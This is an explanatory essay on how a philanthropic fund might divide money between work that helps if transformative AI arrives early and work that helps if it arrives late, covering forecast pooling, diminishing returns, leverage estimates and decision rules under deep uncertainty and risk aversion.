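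Forecasters who rely on the same evidence should get less weight than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a fourth forecaster, Dev, reads Anna's analysis, finds it convincing and also says 75%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean rises from 40% to 49% and the geometric mean from 32% to 43%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. If Dev did no work of his own, he and Anna should share one forecaster's weight, which returns the means to 40% and 32%. If he checked some of her evidence independently, the pair might deserve one and a half times one forecaster's weight, which would make the arithmetic mean 45%.

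Real timeline forecasts also rely on overlapping evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single source of evidence for their new forecast, and Zvi describes many other people revising their timelines in response to it. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If its estimate is too high, many forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

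Forecasters also borrow from each other. In August, Kokotajlo estimated how quickly AI's speed-up of programmers' work was growing. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that the speed-up, measured as the gain over working without AI, was doubling about every three and a half months. He used five months, partly because he respected the opinions of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower. A fund that averages Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's therefore counts some of Lifland's judgement twice. Both forecasts also use the same model with different inputs, so any mistake in its structure would affect both.

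Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on programming speed, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, gave nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, so their agreement is less convincing than if three separate teams had reached the same date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

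A fund also should not count a model and the person who runs it as two forecasters. Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He thought that was overconfident and lowered it to 60%, so his final figure already reflects the model's.

Evidence that other forecasts don't already use deserves extra attention. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that several famous forecasts of rapid progress rely on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. He thinks data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much less capability on messy, real-world work. His analysis uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company in METR's report, so both sources may be right about different companies. A fund would learn more by adding Naam's view than by adding another forecast based on METR's report.

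Both pooling rules also give too little weight to independent evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% that AI will arrive early, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that is three times as likely if AI arrives early as if it doesn't. Both now say 75%, so either kind of average is also 75%. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds by three twice and say 90%. But most timeline forecasters read much of the same material, so averaging their forecasts is probably closer to the truth than multiplying their evidence together as if it were all separate.

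### When some forecasters have better records

Forecasters with better records should usually get more weight. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Assuming that the leaders' predictions for the next six months would take six to 18 months to come true would have worked fairly well.

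If Carla had the worst record of the three, the fund might give her half as much weight as Anna or Ben. The arithmetic mean would then rise from 40% to 47%, and the geometric mean from 32% to 42%. Changing one forecaster's weight can matter about as much as changing the pooling rule.

The fund has reasons to adjust weights cautiously. Forecasters who habitually predict fast progress look good whenever progress is unexpectedly fast, and 18 months is a short test. Predicting next year's AI capabilities is also different from predicting when AI will transform civilisation. If a group's errors are consistently in one direction, as with the company leaders' slightly early dates, the fund can correct the group's dates before pooling instead of reducing its weight.

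The fund should give the AI Impacts survey less weight than a new survey of the same people, because its respondents answered in December 2024 and hadn't seen any of the progress of the next two years. The survey probably also underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it drew on. It is still useful evidence of what a large group of researchers thought at the time.

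In the example, the fund has no track records for Anna, Ben and Carla and no sign that they copied each other, so it weights their forecasts equally and takes the arithmetic mean, which is 40%. The choice of rule matters because the other rule gives 32%, which is below the fund's one-third threshold for fast work.

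## Computing the expected-value split

To compute its expected-value split, the example fund first multiplies its credence in each arrival date by the leverage of the work that would help if AI arrived then. The result is that work's *weight*, which is 0.8 for fast work and 0.6 for slow work, as before. The fund also needs to know how quickly returns diminish as it spends more.

A *returns curve*, f(x), shows how the good that a kind of work does grows with the x million dollars spent on it. If the fund spends F million on fast work and S million on slow work, the expected value of its budget is

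EV = 0.8 × f(F) + 0.6 × f(S), where F + S = 100

The fund can find the best split by comparing the last million dollars it spends on each kind of work. If the last million of fast work does more good in expectation than the last million of slow work, the fund should move money to fast work. As it does so, further fast work becomes less valuable and the remaining slow work becomes more valuable, until the two are equal and moving money no longer helps. If f′(x) is the slope of the returns curve, the best split satisfies

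0.8 × f′(F) = 0.6 × f′(S)

The same rule works for any number of arrival dates and grants. If a grant does good under several dates, its expected value includes the good it does under each one, weighted by the credence in that date.

### What diminishing returns do to the split

With constant returns the slope never changes, so the whole $100 million still goes to fast work.

With square-root returns, four times the money does twice as much good. The slope of √x is 1/(2√x), and at the best split an extra dollar does the same expected good in either kind of work, so √F / √S = 0.8 / 0.6. Squaring both sides gives F / S = 16 / 9, or $64 million for fast work and $36 million for slow work.

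With logarithmic returns, every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $20 million to $40 million. The slope is proportional to 1/x, so F / S = 0.8 / 0.6, which gives about $57 million to fast work and $43 million to slow work.

One formula covers all these cases. If the slope is proportional to 1/xᵏ, where k measures how quickly returns diminish, the best split is

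F / S = (0.8 / 0.6)^(1/k)

Square-root returns have a k of one-half and logarithmic returns have a k of 1. As k approaches zero, returns become almost constant, and nearly the whole budget goes to the side with even slightly more weight. If k is much larger than 1, the split is close to even whatever the weights. Karnofsky's guess that ten times the money does about twice the good implies a k of about 0.7, which gives a split of 60 to 40.

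Research probably has roughly logarithmic returns. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of working on a problem of unknown difficulty often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. If a problem might take anything from $1 million to $1 billion to solve, doubling spending from $10 million to $20 million may be about as likely to solve it as doubling spending from $100 million to $200 million.

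This fits alignment research better than a stockpile of masks, since the second million dollars buys about as many masks as the first. It also doesn't fit projects with a minimum size. If a vaccine plant costs $50 million, a fund with $43 million for slow work can't usefully buy part of one, so it should compare whole budgets instead of the last dollar spent on each. A pure logarithmic curve also assigns enormous value to the first few dollars spent on anything, which is a poor reason to make a small grant for every conceivable arrival date.

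### When averaging gives the same answer as buckets

A fund that sizes its buckets by credence wastes much less money when returns diminish. With constant returns, buckets of $40 million and $60 million do only as much expected good as $85 million split in the best way, so the fund in effect wastes $15 million. With square-root or logarithmic returns, it wastes only about $6 million.

Expected-value integration can give the same split as those buckets. If fast and slow work have equal leverage and returns are logarithmic, each arrival date's best share of the budget equals the credence in it. With credences of 0.4 and 0.6, the fund would spend $40 million on fast work and $60 million on slow work. A funder who likes proportional buckets may therefore be making a reasonable guess about returns, without treating timeline camps as agents. But the match depends on both assumptions. With equal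 leverage and square-root returns, for example, the best split is 31 to 69.

The fund also has to allow for what other funders spend. Suppose returns are logarithmic and they already spend $100 million on fast work and $40 million on slow work. With the example fund's $100 million, total spending will be $240 million, and the best overall split is about $137 million for fast work and $103 million for slow work. The fund should therefore contribute about $37 million to fast work and $63 million to slow work, even though fast work has the higher weight.

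In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord similarly says that someone in the field should address each plausible timeframe, but individuals can specialise. He thinks governments prepare too little for early arrival, while people already working on AI risk may prepare too little for later dates. If he is right, a philanthropic fund's best split depends partly on which group's work it adds to.

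### Using the lower credence

The geometric mean of the three forecasts gave the fund a 32% credence in early arrival (32.1% before rounding). The weight on fast work then falls to 0.64, and the weight on slow work rises to 0.68.

| Returns | Fast/slow split at 40% credence | Fast/slow split at 32% credence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100/0 | 0/100 |
| Square-root | 64/36 | 47/53 |
| Logarithmic | 57/43 | 49/51 |

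With constant returns, the choice of pooling rule moves the entire budget. If 40% is the right credence, a fund that uses 32% wastes the equivalent of $25 million. With logarithmic returns, the same mistake moves about $9 million and wastes only about $1.5 million. A fund that believes its returns diminish quickly therefore doesn't need to debate the pooling rule for long.

### How Forethought estimates leverage

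The example fund assumes that fast work has twice the leverage of slow work. An actual estimate would have to account for how the world might differ depending on when advanced AI arrives. Forethought compares three arrival dates in a January 2026 note that it describes as rough. In the 2027 scenario, a leading American company probably automates AI research, AI then improves very quickly, and the rest of the world looks much as it does today. By 2035, AI has had a decade to spread through the economy, and China may well be ahead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and AI probably improves more slowly after AI research is automated.

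The note separates two ways to improve the long-term future. The first is to reduce the risk that AI takes over. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The second is to improve the future if AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

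This means that someone working on takeover risk also needs to know how well the world would handle its other problems. The note's authors, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, each estimated the value of a future without an AI takeover by multiplying four probabilities:

- nobody gains extreme power, which they define as fewer than 20 people controlling almost all the world's resources;
- the world avoids other catastrophes;
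- enough people with good values have influence;
- those people don't lock in bad ideas or fail to make good bargains with others.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's and MacAskill's figures differ by a factor of three to five, mainly because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about people's values. But the comparison between dates depends on the ratio between each person's figures for the two scenarios, and these ratios are closer. On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and on MacAskill's it is worth 54% more. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario therefore does as much good as cutting it in the 2027 scenario by about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or about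 1.5 on MacAskill's.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may pass that test, because if AI arrives soon, takeover risk is probably higher and fewer people will have had time to work on it. Funders are less likely to pass it, because a later arrival gives them more time to build up new projects. With slower progress afterwards, they may also have a long period in which they can pay for AI systems that do research as well as people, and they could run many copies of a good AI researcher at once.

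If advanced AI arrives later, the money and people available also have more time to grow. Forethought says the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be two to six times as large after eight years. But governments and other philanthropists would probably also be spending more by then, leaving fewer neglected opportunities.

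Forethought tentatively favours the 2045 scenario for work that would improve a future without a takeover. Humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover in that scenario, so improvements are more likely to matter. Forethought doesn't know whether they would also be easier to make. People would understand the problems better after two more decades of research, but today's AI-safety community might no longer influence the companies or governments then in the lead.

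These results cast doubt on the example fund's assumption that a dollar has twice the leverage in the early case. That assumption would be easier to defend for a few million dollars paid to researchers who are ready to start than for a large programme that first had to find them. The fund can't use the results to choose between its fast and slow work, because Forethought mostly compares similar work under different arrival dates.

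### Does early arrival make slow projects a bad bet?

Ord uses the example of writing a book to test the case against slow projects. He thinks a book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have with no risk of finishing too late. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says that some five-year projects might lose as much as half their expected value, but that this matters little if they would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives.

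The LessWrong commenter who raised the "better futures" argument favoured focusing on short timelines, mainly because work has more leverage there. If AI arrives soon, less will have changed by then, so people can aim their work more precisely, and there is more danger to reduce. Thinking about concrete events in the near future may also help people avoid some biases.

Ord's book has to do more good to be worth writing if work has more leverage when AI arrives early. Suppose Ord could instead do something that helps immediately. If leverage is the same whenever AI arrives, the book needs to do at least 1.25 times as much good as the alternative (1 divided by 0.8, the chance that AI arrives late). If the alternative does three times as much good when AI arrives early as when it arrives late, its average value is 1.4 (20% of 3 plus 80% of 1), and the book needs to do at least 1.75 times as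 much good as the alternative does when AI arrives late. Ord's argument still works for a project that is ten times better, but not for one that is 50% better. He accepts the general point, and says the neglect of AI safety today can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on Coefficient Giving's Substack, applies similar reasoning to a master's degree in public policy. It weights each period by the share of important AI decisions that will be made in it, since some will come before transformative AI arrives and others after. The post takes its initial weights from Ryan Greenblatt, multiplies them by rough estimates of leverage, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

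| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The student would study in 2027 and 2028, then be 40% more effective until the end of 2036. Before the adjustment, the student loses 15 points of impact by studying and gains 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is worth taking. After the adjustment, the student loses 44 and gains only about 17. The post's author says the leverage figures are quite possibly totally wrong, since they come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question. But the degree stops being worthwhile once leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times leverage in 2029–2036, so the decision depends less on the exact leverage figures than the percentages in the table do.

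The LessWrong commenter also thought that work for short timelines stays fairly useful if AI takes longer, while work for long timelines is less useful if AI arrives soon. Suppose the example fund's fast work keeps 10% of its value in the late case. At the fund's 40% credence, the weight on fast work rises from 0.8 to 0.92, because that work now also does 0.2 units of good in the late case, which is the likelier one. At a 32% credence with constant returns, the whole budget would move back from slow work to fast work if fast work kept only about 3% of its value in the late case.

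Transfer can also be negative. Another commenter doubted that acting on short timelines is harmless if they turn out to be wrong, citing AI companies that use the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing AI forward. A fund that paid for something similar could do harm in the late case and would have to subtract that harm from the weight it gives fast work.

### The value of biosecurity and nuclear work

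Start-up time makes biosecurity and nuclear work even more sensitive to the arrival date. In the earlier example, nuclear war has a 1% chance each year and preparations stop helping once AI arrives. A project that needs five years to set up before it reduces that chance by a tenth achieves nothing if transformative AI arrives in five years. It lowers the total risk of nuclear war by about half a percentage point if AI arrives in ten years, and by nearly two points if AI arrives in thirty.

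Forethought's estimates show a similar pattern. Taylor puts the chance of catastrophes other than an AI takeover, mainly wars and bioweapons, at 3% in the 2027 scenario, 4% in the 2035 scenario and 5% in the 2045 one. MacAskill's figures are 1.5%, 3% and 4.5%. These probabilities cover roughly the next century and are conditional on neither AI nor a tiny group of people taking control. By these estimates, completely successful biosecurity and nuclear work could prevent about 1.7 to 3 times as much risk in the 2045 scenario as in the 2027 one.

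The length of the gap between early AI and superintelligence complicates this pattern. According to *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, a short gap means that AI adds less to biological risk, but it also makes AI takeover more likely because people have little time to make AI safe. By this argument, people who expect slower progress should worry more about pandemics, even though they tend to worry less about a takeover.

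*Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* disputes the general rule that AI makes work in every other field pointless. A more moderate claim is that transformative AI would remove 50–90% of such work's value. The example fund's slow work would then keep 10–50% of its value in the early case, and its weight would rise from 0.6 to between 0.64 and 0.8. At 0.8, it would equal fast work, if fast work still did no good in the late case. The fund therefore needs to estimate how much its pandemic and nuclear projects would achieve after an early arrival, even if it is confident that they would achieve less.

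### How much the leverage estimate matters

The fund's estimate that fast work has twice the leverage of slow work could easily be wrong. The table shows fast work's share of the budget under other estimates. The first three columns of results use a 40% credence in early arrival, and the last uses 32%.

| Leverage of fast work relative to slow work | Constant returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns | Logarithmic returns, 32% credence |
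|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% | 25% | 19% |
| 1 | 0% | 31% | 40% | 32% |
| 1.5 | Any split | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 2 | 100% | 64% | 57% | 49% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 67% | 59% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 73% | 65% |

Even with logarithmic returns, uncertainty about leverage means that fast work's share could be anywhere from 25% to 73% at the fund's 40% credence. Lowering the credence to 32% changes the share by at most about nine percentage points. If the fund is this unsure about leverage, it should spend less time forecasting when AI will arrive and more time finding out what its grants would achieve.

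With constant returns, a small disagreement about leverage can move the whole budget, as Forethought's figures show. Suppose the example fund's ratio of 2 to 1 counts only how much each kind of work reduces the risk of extinction, not how good the future would be afterwards, and that its early and late cases resemble Forethought's 2027 and 2035 scenarios. If we ignore any remaining takeover risk, Taylor's estimates would reduce fast work's relative leverage to about 1.56, and MacAskill's would reduce it to about 1.29. The fund needs a ratio above 1.5 to choose fast work, so it would put all $100 million into fast work on Taylor's figures and all of it into slow work on MacAskill's. With logarithmic returns, fast work would get $51 million on Taylor's figures and $46 million on MacAskill's.

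Taylor and MacAskill don't claim that their estimates are precise enough for this. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 scenario look best. The four probabilities listed for Taylor's 2045 scenario multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in her results. Using 0.16 would reduce the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%. Taylor and MacAskill see their main contribution as the point that people should account for the value of a future without a takeover as well as the reduction in takeover risk.

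If the fund is unsure about leverage, it can average the possible values, but the average can differ a lot from its best guess. If fast work is equally likely to have one or three times the leverage of slow work, the average is 2 and the budget stays the same. If it is equally likely to have half or eight times the leverage, the average is 4.25, and with logarithmic returns fast work's share rises from 57% to 74%. The higher figure largely determines the average, so the fund should check it especially carefully.

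## Choosing a split when the probabilities cannot be trusted

The example fund got its 40% credence by averaging forecasts of 75%, 40% and 5%. It might reasonably doubt that an average of such different numbers means much. Yet with constant returns, where the whole $100 million goes depends on whether that average is above or below one-third. Some decision theorists think that nobody should rely on a single probability when the evidence is this poor.

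### Deep uncertainty and imprecise credences

Researchers who study long-term planning call this situation *deep uncertainty*. The definition quoted in *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) covers cases in which people can list several plausible outcomes but can't rank them by likelihood, and worse cases in which people know only that they don't know.

An *imprecise credence* is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asks how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste. An answer of 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%. Many philosophers would accept a range, such as 10% to 80%, because they think the evidence doesn't support any exact number and that even a faster or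 cleverer reasoner would have a range. Elga thinks that giving a range is a mistake.

Suppose the example fund replaces its 40% with a range of 20% to 60%, which includes both Ord's forecast and Kokotajlo's.

### Whether AI timelines qualify

Transformative AI has no close precedent. Keynes thought there was no scientific basis for calculating when a new invention would become obsolete, even though there were earlier inventions to compare it with. Forecasters also disagree about what counts as AGI. Ord's essay for Forethought mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that existing AI already qualifies, while other forecasters expect AGI decades from now.

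The forecasts have also changed a lot. According to Ord, the average Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five over a five-year period, and AI researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% between surveys in 2022 and 2023. This is weaker evidence of unreliability than it looks, because good forecasters should change their minds when there is a lot of news. Still, a fund that expects its credence to change this much again may not want to base its whole split on today's figure.

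Ord agrees that the evidence can't determine the arrival date, but his broad distribution arguably expresses that ignorance already. On this view, a planner faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty, and using a range of probabilities would count the same ignorance twice. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* also lists choosing a plan that "minimises regret rather than maximises impact" as a mistake, which seems to count against one of the rules below.

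But a distribution can cover a wide range of dates and still assign exact probabilities. Ord's gives a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years. Someone who thinks the evidence can't distinguish 20% from 50% will want to know why the fund should use either. This objection is narrower than a general distrust of speculative forecasting, since the same person may be willing to rule out 1% and 99%.

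### Two cautious rules that disagree

Several decision rules need no probabilities at all. *Maximin* chooses the option with the best worst case. If the example fund spends F million on fast work, it achieves 2F units of good if AI arrives early and 100 − F units if AI arrives late. The worse of these two results is highest when they are equal:

2F = 100 − F, so F = 33.3

Maximin therefore gives $33 million to fast work and $67 million to slow work. The fund achieves about 67 units whenever AI arrives.

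*Minimax regret* looks at missed good instead. The *regret* of a budget in a given case is the difference between what it achieves and what the best budget for that case would have achieved. If AI arrives early, the best budget was all fast work, worth 200 units, so the fund's regret is 200 − 2F. If AI arrives late, the best budget was all slow work, worth 100 units, so its regret is F. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

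200 − 2F = F, so F = 66.7

The fund now gives $67 million to fast work and $33 million to slow work, the reverse of the maximin split.

| Rule | Fast/slow split | Good if AI arrives early | Good if AI arrives late | Largest regret | Expected good at 40% credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100/0 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Buckets sized by credence | 40/60 | 80 | 60 | 120 | 68 |
| Maximin | 33/67 | 67 | 67 | 133 | 67 |
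| Minimax regret | 67/33 | 133 | 33 | 67 | 73 |

The rules disagree because fast work achieves twice as much per dollar. Maximin favors spending less on it, since it needs only half as much money for the same result, while minimax regret favors spending more, since neglecting it would waste the bigger opportunity. The maximin split has a higher maximum regret than putting everything into fast work. Both rules are cautious, so a funder who wants to be cautious because the date is unknown still has to decide whether to spend more or less on fast work.

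The two rules still give different splits when returns diminish. With square-root returns, maximin gives fast work only $20 million, while minimax regret gives it $64 million. The second figure matches the expected-value split at a 40% credence only by a coincidence of the fund's numbers.

Neither rule uses the 40% chance of early arrival, so the splits would be the same if every forecaster put that chance at 5% or 95%.

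### The statistical argument for spreading money

The economist Charles Manski has made the best-known case for minimax regret as a reason to diversify. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (2009), he imagines a fatal disease called x-pox that will infect a whole community. Doctors have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but not which one, and taking both is fatal. If the health agency gives everyone the same treatment, everyone lives or everyone dies, whereas giving each treatment to half of the people ensures that half survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy.

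A similar argument applies to worldview diversification, where a funder has two causes and doesn't know how much good a dollar does in either. A Bayesian, who puts a probability on every possibility and maximises expected value, works out which cause is better on average and gives it the whole budget. A minimax decision-maker assumes the true values will be whichever ones make the chosen budget fall furthest short of the best one. If one cause gets everything, the worst case is that it is useless and the other is excellent, so it is better to fund both. If neither cause can do harm, each one's share should be proportional to the most good a dollar could do there. Fast work can do up to 2 units of good per million dollars and slow work up to 1, so fast work again gets two-thirds of the budget.

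The contrast depends on several assumptions. Returns must be constant, since a Bayesian facing diminishing returns would usually fund both causes too. The two causes' ranges of possible value must also overlap. If the worst case for one is better than the best case for the other, even the minimax decision-maker funds only the better one. Each cause also needs an upper limit on how much good a dollar could do, which cannot be estimated from data. Without a limit, a funder could claim a tiny chance that a grant to an opera house prevents human extinction. Someone therefore has to choose the limits, and that choice determines how the budget is split. Even under these assumptions, the argument supports diversifying only for a funder who already accepts minimax regret, and it gives no reason to accept it.

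*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* describes a related result, in which an even split comes close to maximising the minimum expected value. The result holds only if the options are very ambiguous and about equally so. A fund that knows far more about mask stockpiles than about alignment research couldn't use it to justify a 50–50 split.

### Which cases and options the fund lists

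The cautious rules replace probabilities with a list of cases, and the list can matter as much as the probabilities would have. Suppose the fund adds a case in which AI arrives so late that slow work does only half as much good as in the ordinary late case. This cuts the maximin share for fast work from $33 million to $20 million but doesn't change the minimax regret share. If the fund then adds a very early case in which fast work does 10 units of good per million dollars instead of 2, the maximin share doesn't change, but the minimax regret share rises from $67 million to $91 million. If AI might arrive next month, before either kind of work achieves anything, every split has a worst case of zero and maximin can't choose between them.

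None of these changes requires anyone to say how likely the new case is. But the fund would probably leave out cases that seemed too far-fetched, which means using rough probabilities without writing them down.

Manski's formula has the same sensitivity. In one of his examples, a school district knows that its students complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school, but a new preparatory programme could lead to an average anywhere from 0 to 4. Under minimax regret, the district would put 32.5% of students in the programme, which is the largest possible gain (4 − 2.7) divided by the range (4 − 0). If the district assumed a maximum of 3.5 instead, the share would fall to 23%.

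Under minimax regret, an option that the fund would never choose can also change the split. Suppose a reckless project costs the full $100 million, does 400 units of good if AI arrives early, and does 200 units of harm if AI arrives late. The fund rejects it under minimax regret because its regret in the late case would be 300. But its possible 400 units raise the regret of every other budget in the early case, so the fund now puts all $100 million into fast work instead of $67 million.

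### Ignoring evidence and changing course

A rule that does not use probabilities also does not use evidence about them. If the fund learned that the chance of early arrival was only 5%, its minimax-regret budget would have an expected value of 38 units, compared with 95 if it spent everything on slow work. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds an extreme case in the medical and social policy problems it studies, where a planner who follows maximin keeps the existing treatment regardless of the data.

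The fund can partly avoid this by applying the rules to its range of credences instead of to the cases alone. It would then compare budgets by their lowest expected value, or their largest expected regret, at any credence from 20% to 60%. Both splits happen to stay the same with that range. If new evidence lowered the top of the range to 45%, the minimax-regret budget for fast work would fall from $67 million to $47 million. The maximin budget for fast work would stay at $33 million as long as the range included one-third.

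Elga objects to using a range of credences at all. In a version of his argument adapted to the example fund, the board considers a grant in January that would do 12 units of good if AI arrives late and 10 units of harm if it arrives early. The grant is worth making at a 20% credence in early arrival but not at 60%, so a board whose range includes both may turn it down. In February the board considers a grant with the opposite results, and may turn that down too. Yet the two grants together would have done 2 units of good whenever AI arrived. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person who knew both offers were coming would reject both, whereas anyone with a single credence would accept at least one.

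He considers several repairs:

- The board could act on the midpoint of its range. But then it is using 40% again, and the range makes no difference.
- Turning down the January grant could narrow the range towards early arrival. But the board would be changing its forecast without having learned anything about AI.
- The board could plan in January to accept the February grant. But the February grant has the same consequences whether or not there was a January grant, so Elga sees no reason why the earlier decision should bind someone who doesn't mind breaking plans.

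Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. For a fund, the repair of sticking to a plan seems good enough. Staff and grantees suffer when a funder keeps changing its plans, so a fund has ordinary reasons, which Elga's imaginary bettor lacks, to keep to a budget. Elga's argument is still a useful warning to a fund that judges grants one at a time. If such a fund rejects any grant that looks bad at some credence in its range, it may turn down pairs of grants that it should obviously have made.

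### Robust satisficing

*Robust satisficing* is meant to avoid both extremes. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then picking the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Planners who use computer models to compare policies across many possible futures often recommend something similar. Mogensen and Thorstad describe one study in which Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate.

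Suppose the example fund decides that an expected 60 units is good enough. Any budget with between $25 million and $50 million of fast work then passes at every credence from 20% to 60%, and the fund can choose among them on other grounds. If it raises the standard to 70 units, no budget passes across the whole range. Putting all the money into fast work passes over the largest part of it, at any credence of 35% or more. This small increase in the standard moves the fund from a cautious split to the same all-or-nothing bet it would make by maximizing expected value.

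Mogensen and Thorstad give robust satisficing a qualified defence. They share the worry that the best policy under someone's best guess might be terrible under other probabilities that the evidence allows. They also criticise rules that use only the most pessimistic or optimistic probabilities. Philosophers sometimes picture a range of credences as a committee in which each member holds one exact credence. Under maximin, the most pessimistic member decides, whereas robust satisficing compares options by how many members find each one acceptable.

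This resembles *approval voting*, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Under ordinary voting, similar candidates can split their supporters' votes. Spending everything on fast work is best for credences between 33% and 60%, two-thirds of the fund's range, so it would beat spending everything on slow work if each committee member voted only for a favourite. But if the fund listed three slightly different fast programmes, each the favourite in a third of that region, slow work would win even though nothing about AI had changed. Approval voting avoids this problem as long as "good enough" means a fixed amount of good. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the common definition of "good enough" as low regret, because regret depends on the other options available. They add that a catastrophe is still a catastrophe when nobody could have prevented it, so a fixed standard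 suits work on existential risks.

The most serious difficulty is how to count the committee members. If the fund treats every credence from 20% to 60% as equally likely to be right, the average is 40%, so it is back to using a single probability. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that, on some accounts of imprecise credence, no committee member has the right answer, because the right response to the evidence is the range itself. Measuring how much of the range supports an option is then different from assigning a probability. They aren't sure how persuasive this is, and they admit it doesn't help someone who counts possible futures instead of credences, since exactly one of those futures will happen. They also accept that a voting method without a threshold might turn out better than approval voting.

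### When a range of credences changes nothing

Before choosing among these rules, the fund should check whether its range of credences affects the decision. With constant returns and a leverage ratio of 2 to 1, only the one-third threshold matters. If the fund can narrow its range to between 35% and 60%, all fast work has the highest expected value at every credence in that range. If it still applied maximin or minimax regret to the cases alone, ignoring their probabilities, it would choose a budget with a lower expected value at each of those credences. If the range were 5% to 30%, all slow work would have the highest expected value throughout.

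Better evidence about leverage can have the same effect. If fast work had five times the leverage of slow work, the threshold would fall to about 17%, below the entire original range. If it had half the leverage, the threshold would rise to 67%, above the entire range. In either case, the fund could choose a split without resolving its forecasters' disagreement.

The range also matters much less when returns diminish quickly. With constant returns, a fund that spends everything on fast work when the right credence is 20% wastes the equivalent of $50 million, and one that spends everything on slow work when it is 60% wastes about $67 million. With logarithmic returns, the fund's 57–43 split, computed from its 40% credence, wastes at most about $11 million if the right credence is anywhere between 20% and 60%.

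## Choosing a split when the funder is averse to risk

Even if the example fund fully trusted its 40% credence, it might hesitate to put all $100 million into fast work, because it would then have a 60% chance of achieving nothing. A *risk-neutral* funder accepts that chance if the expected value is high enough, while a risk-averse funder will give up some expected value for a more reliable result.

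Funders can be averse to different kinds of risk. *Outcome risk aversion* is a special concern to avoid the worst states of the world, such as human extinction. *Difference-making risk aversion* is a special concern to avoid having done no good, or some harm, with one's own money. Both differ from ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities behind the cautious rules above. A board member who says "we shouldn't bet everything on early arrival" could be worried about the world or about the fund's own record, and these can lead to opposite budgets.

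### Buchak's rule and the example fund

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of rational choice that allows for risk aversion. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, applies it to donors who want only to do the most good. Her *risk-weighted expected utility* (REU) starts with the worst possible result, since the donor is certain to get at least that, and then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a weight. If the results, from worst to best, are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

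REU = x₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × (x₂ − x₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

The *risk function*, r, turns the probability of getting at least a certain improvement into a weight. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 40% chance counts for only 16% of its size, so the donor gives more weight to bad outcomes. Buchak thinks rational people are free to choose their own risk function.

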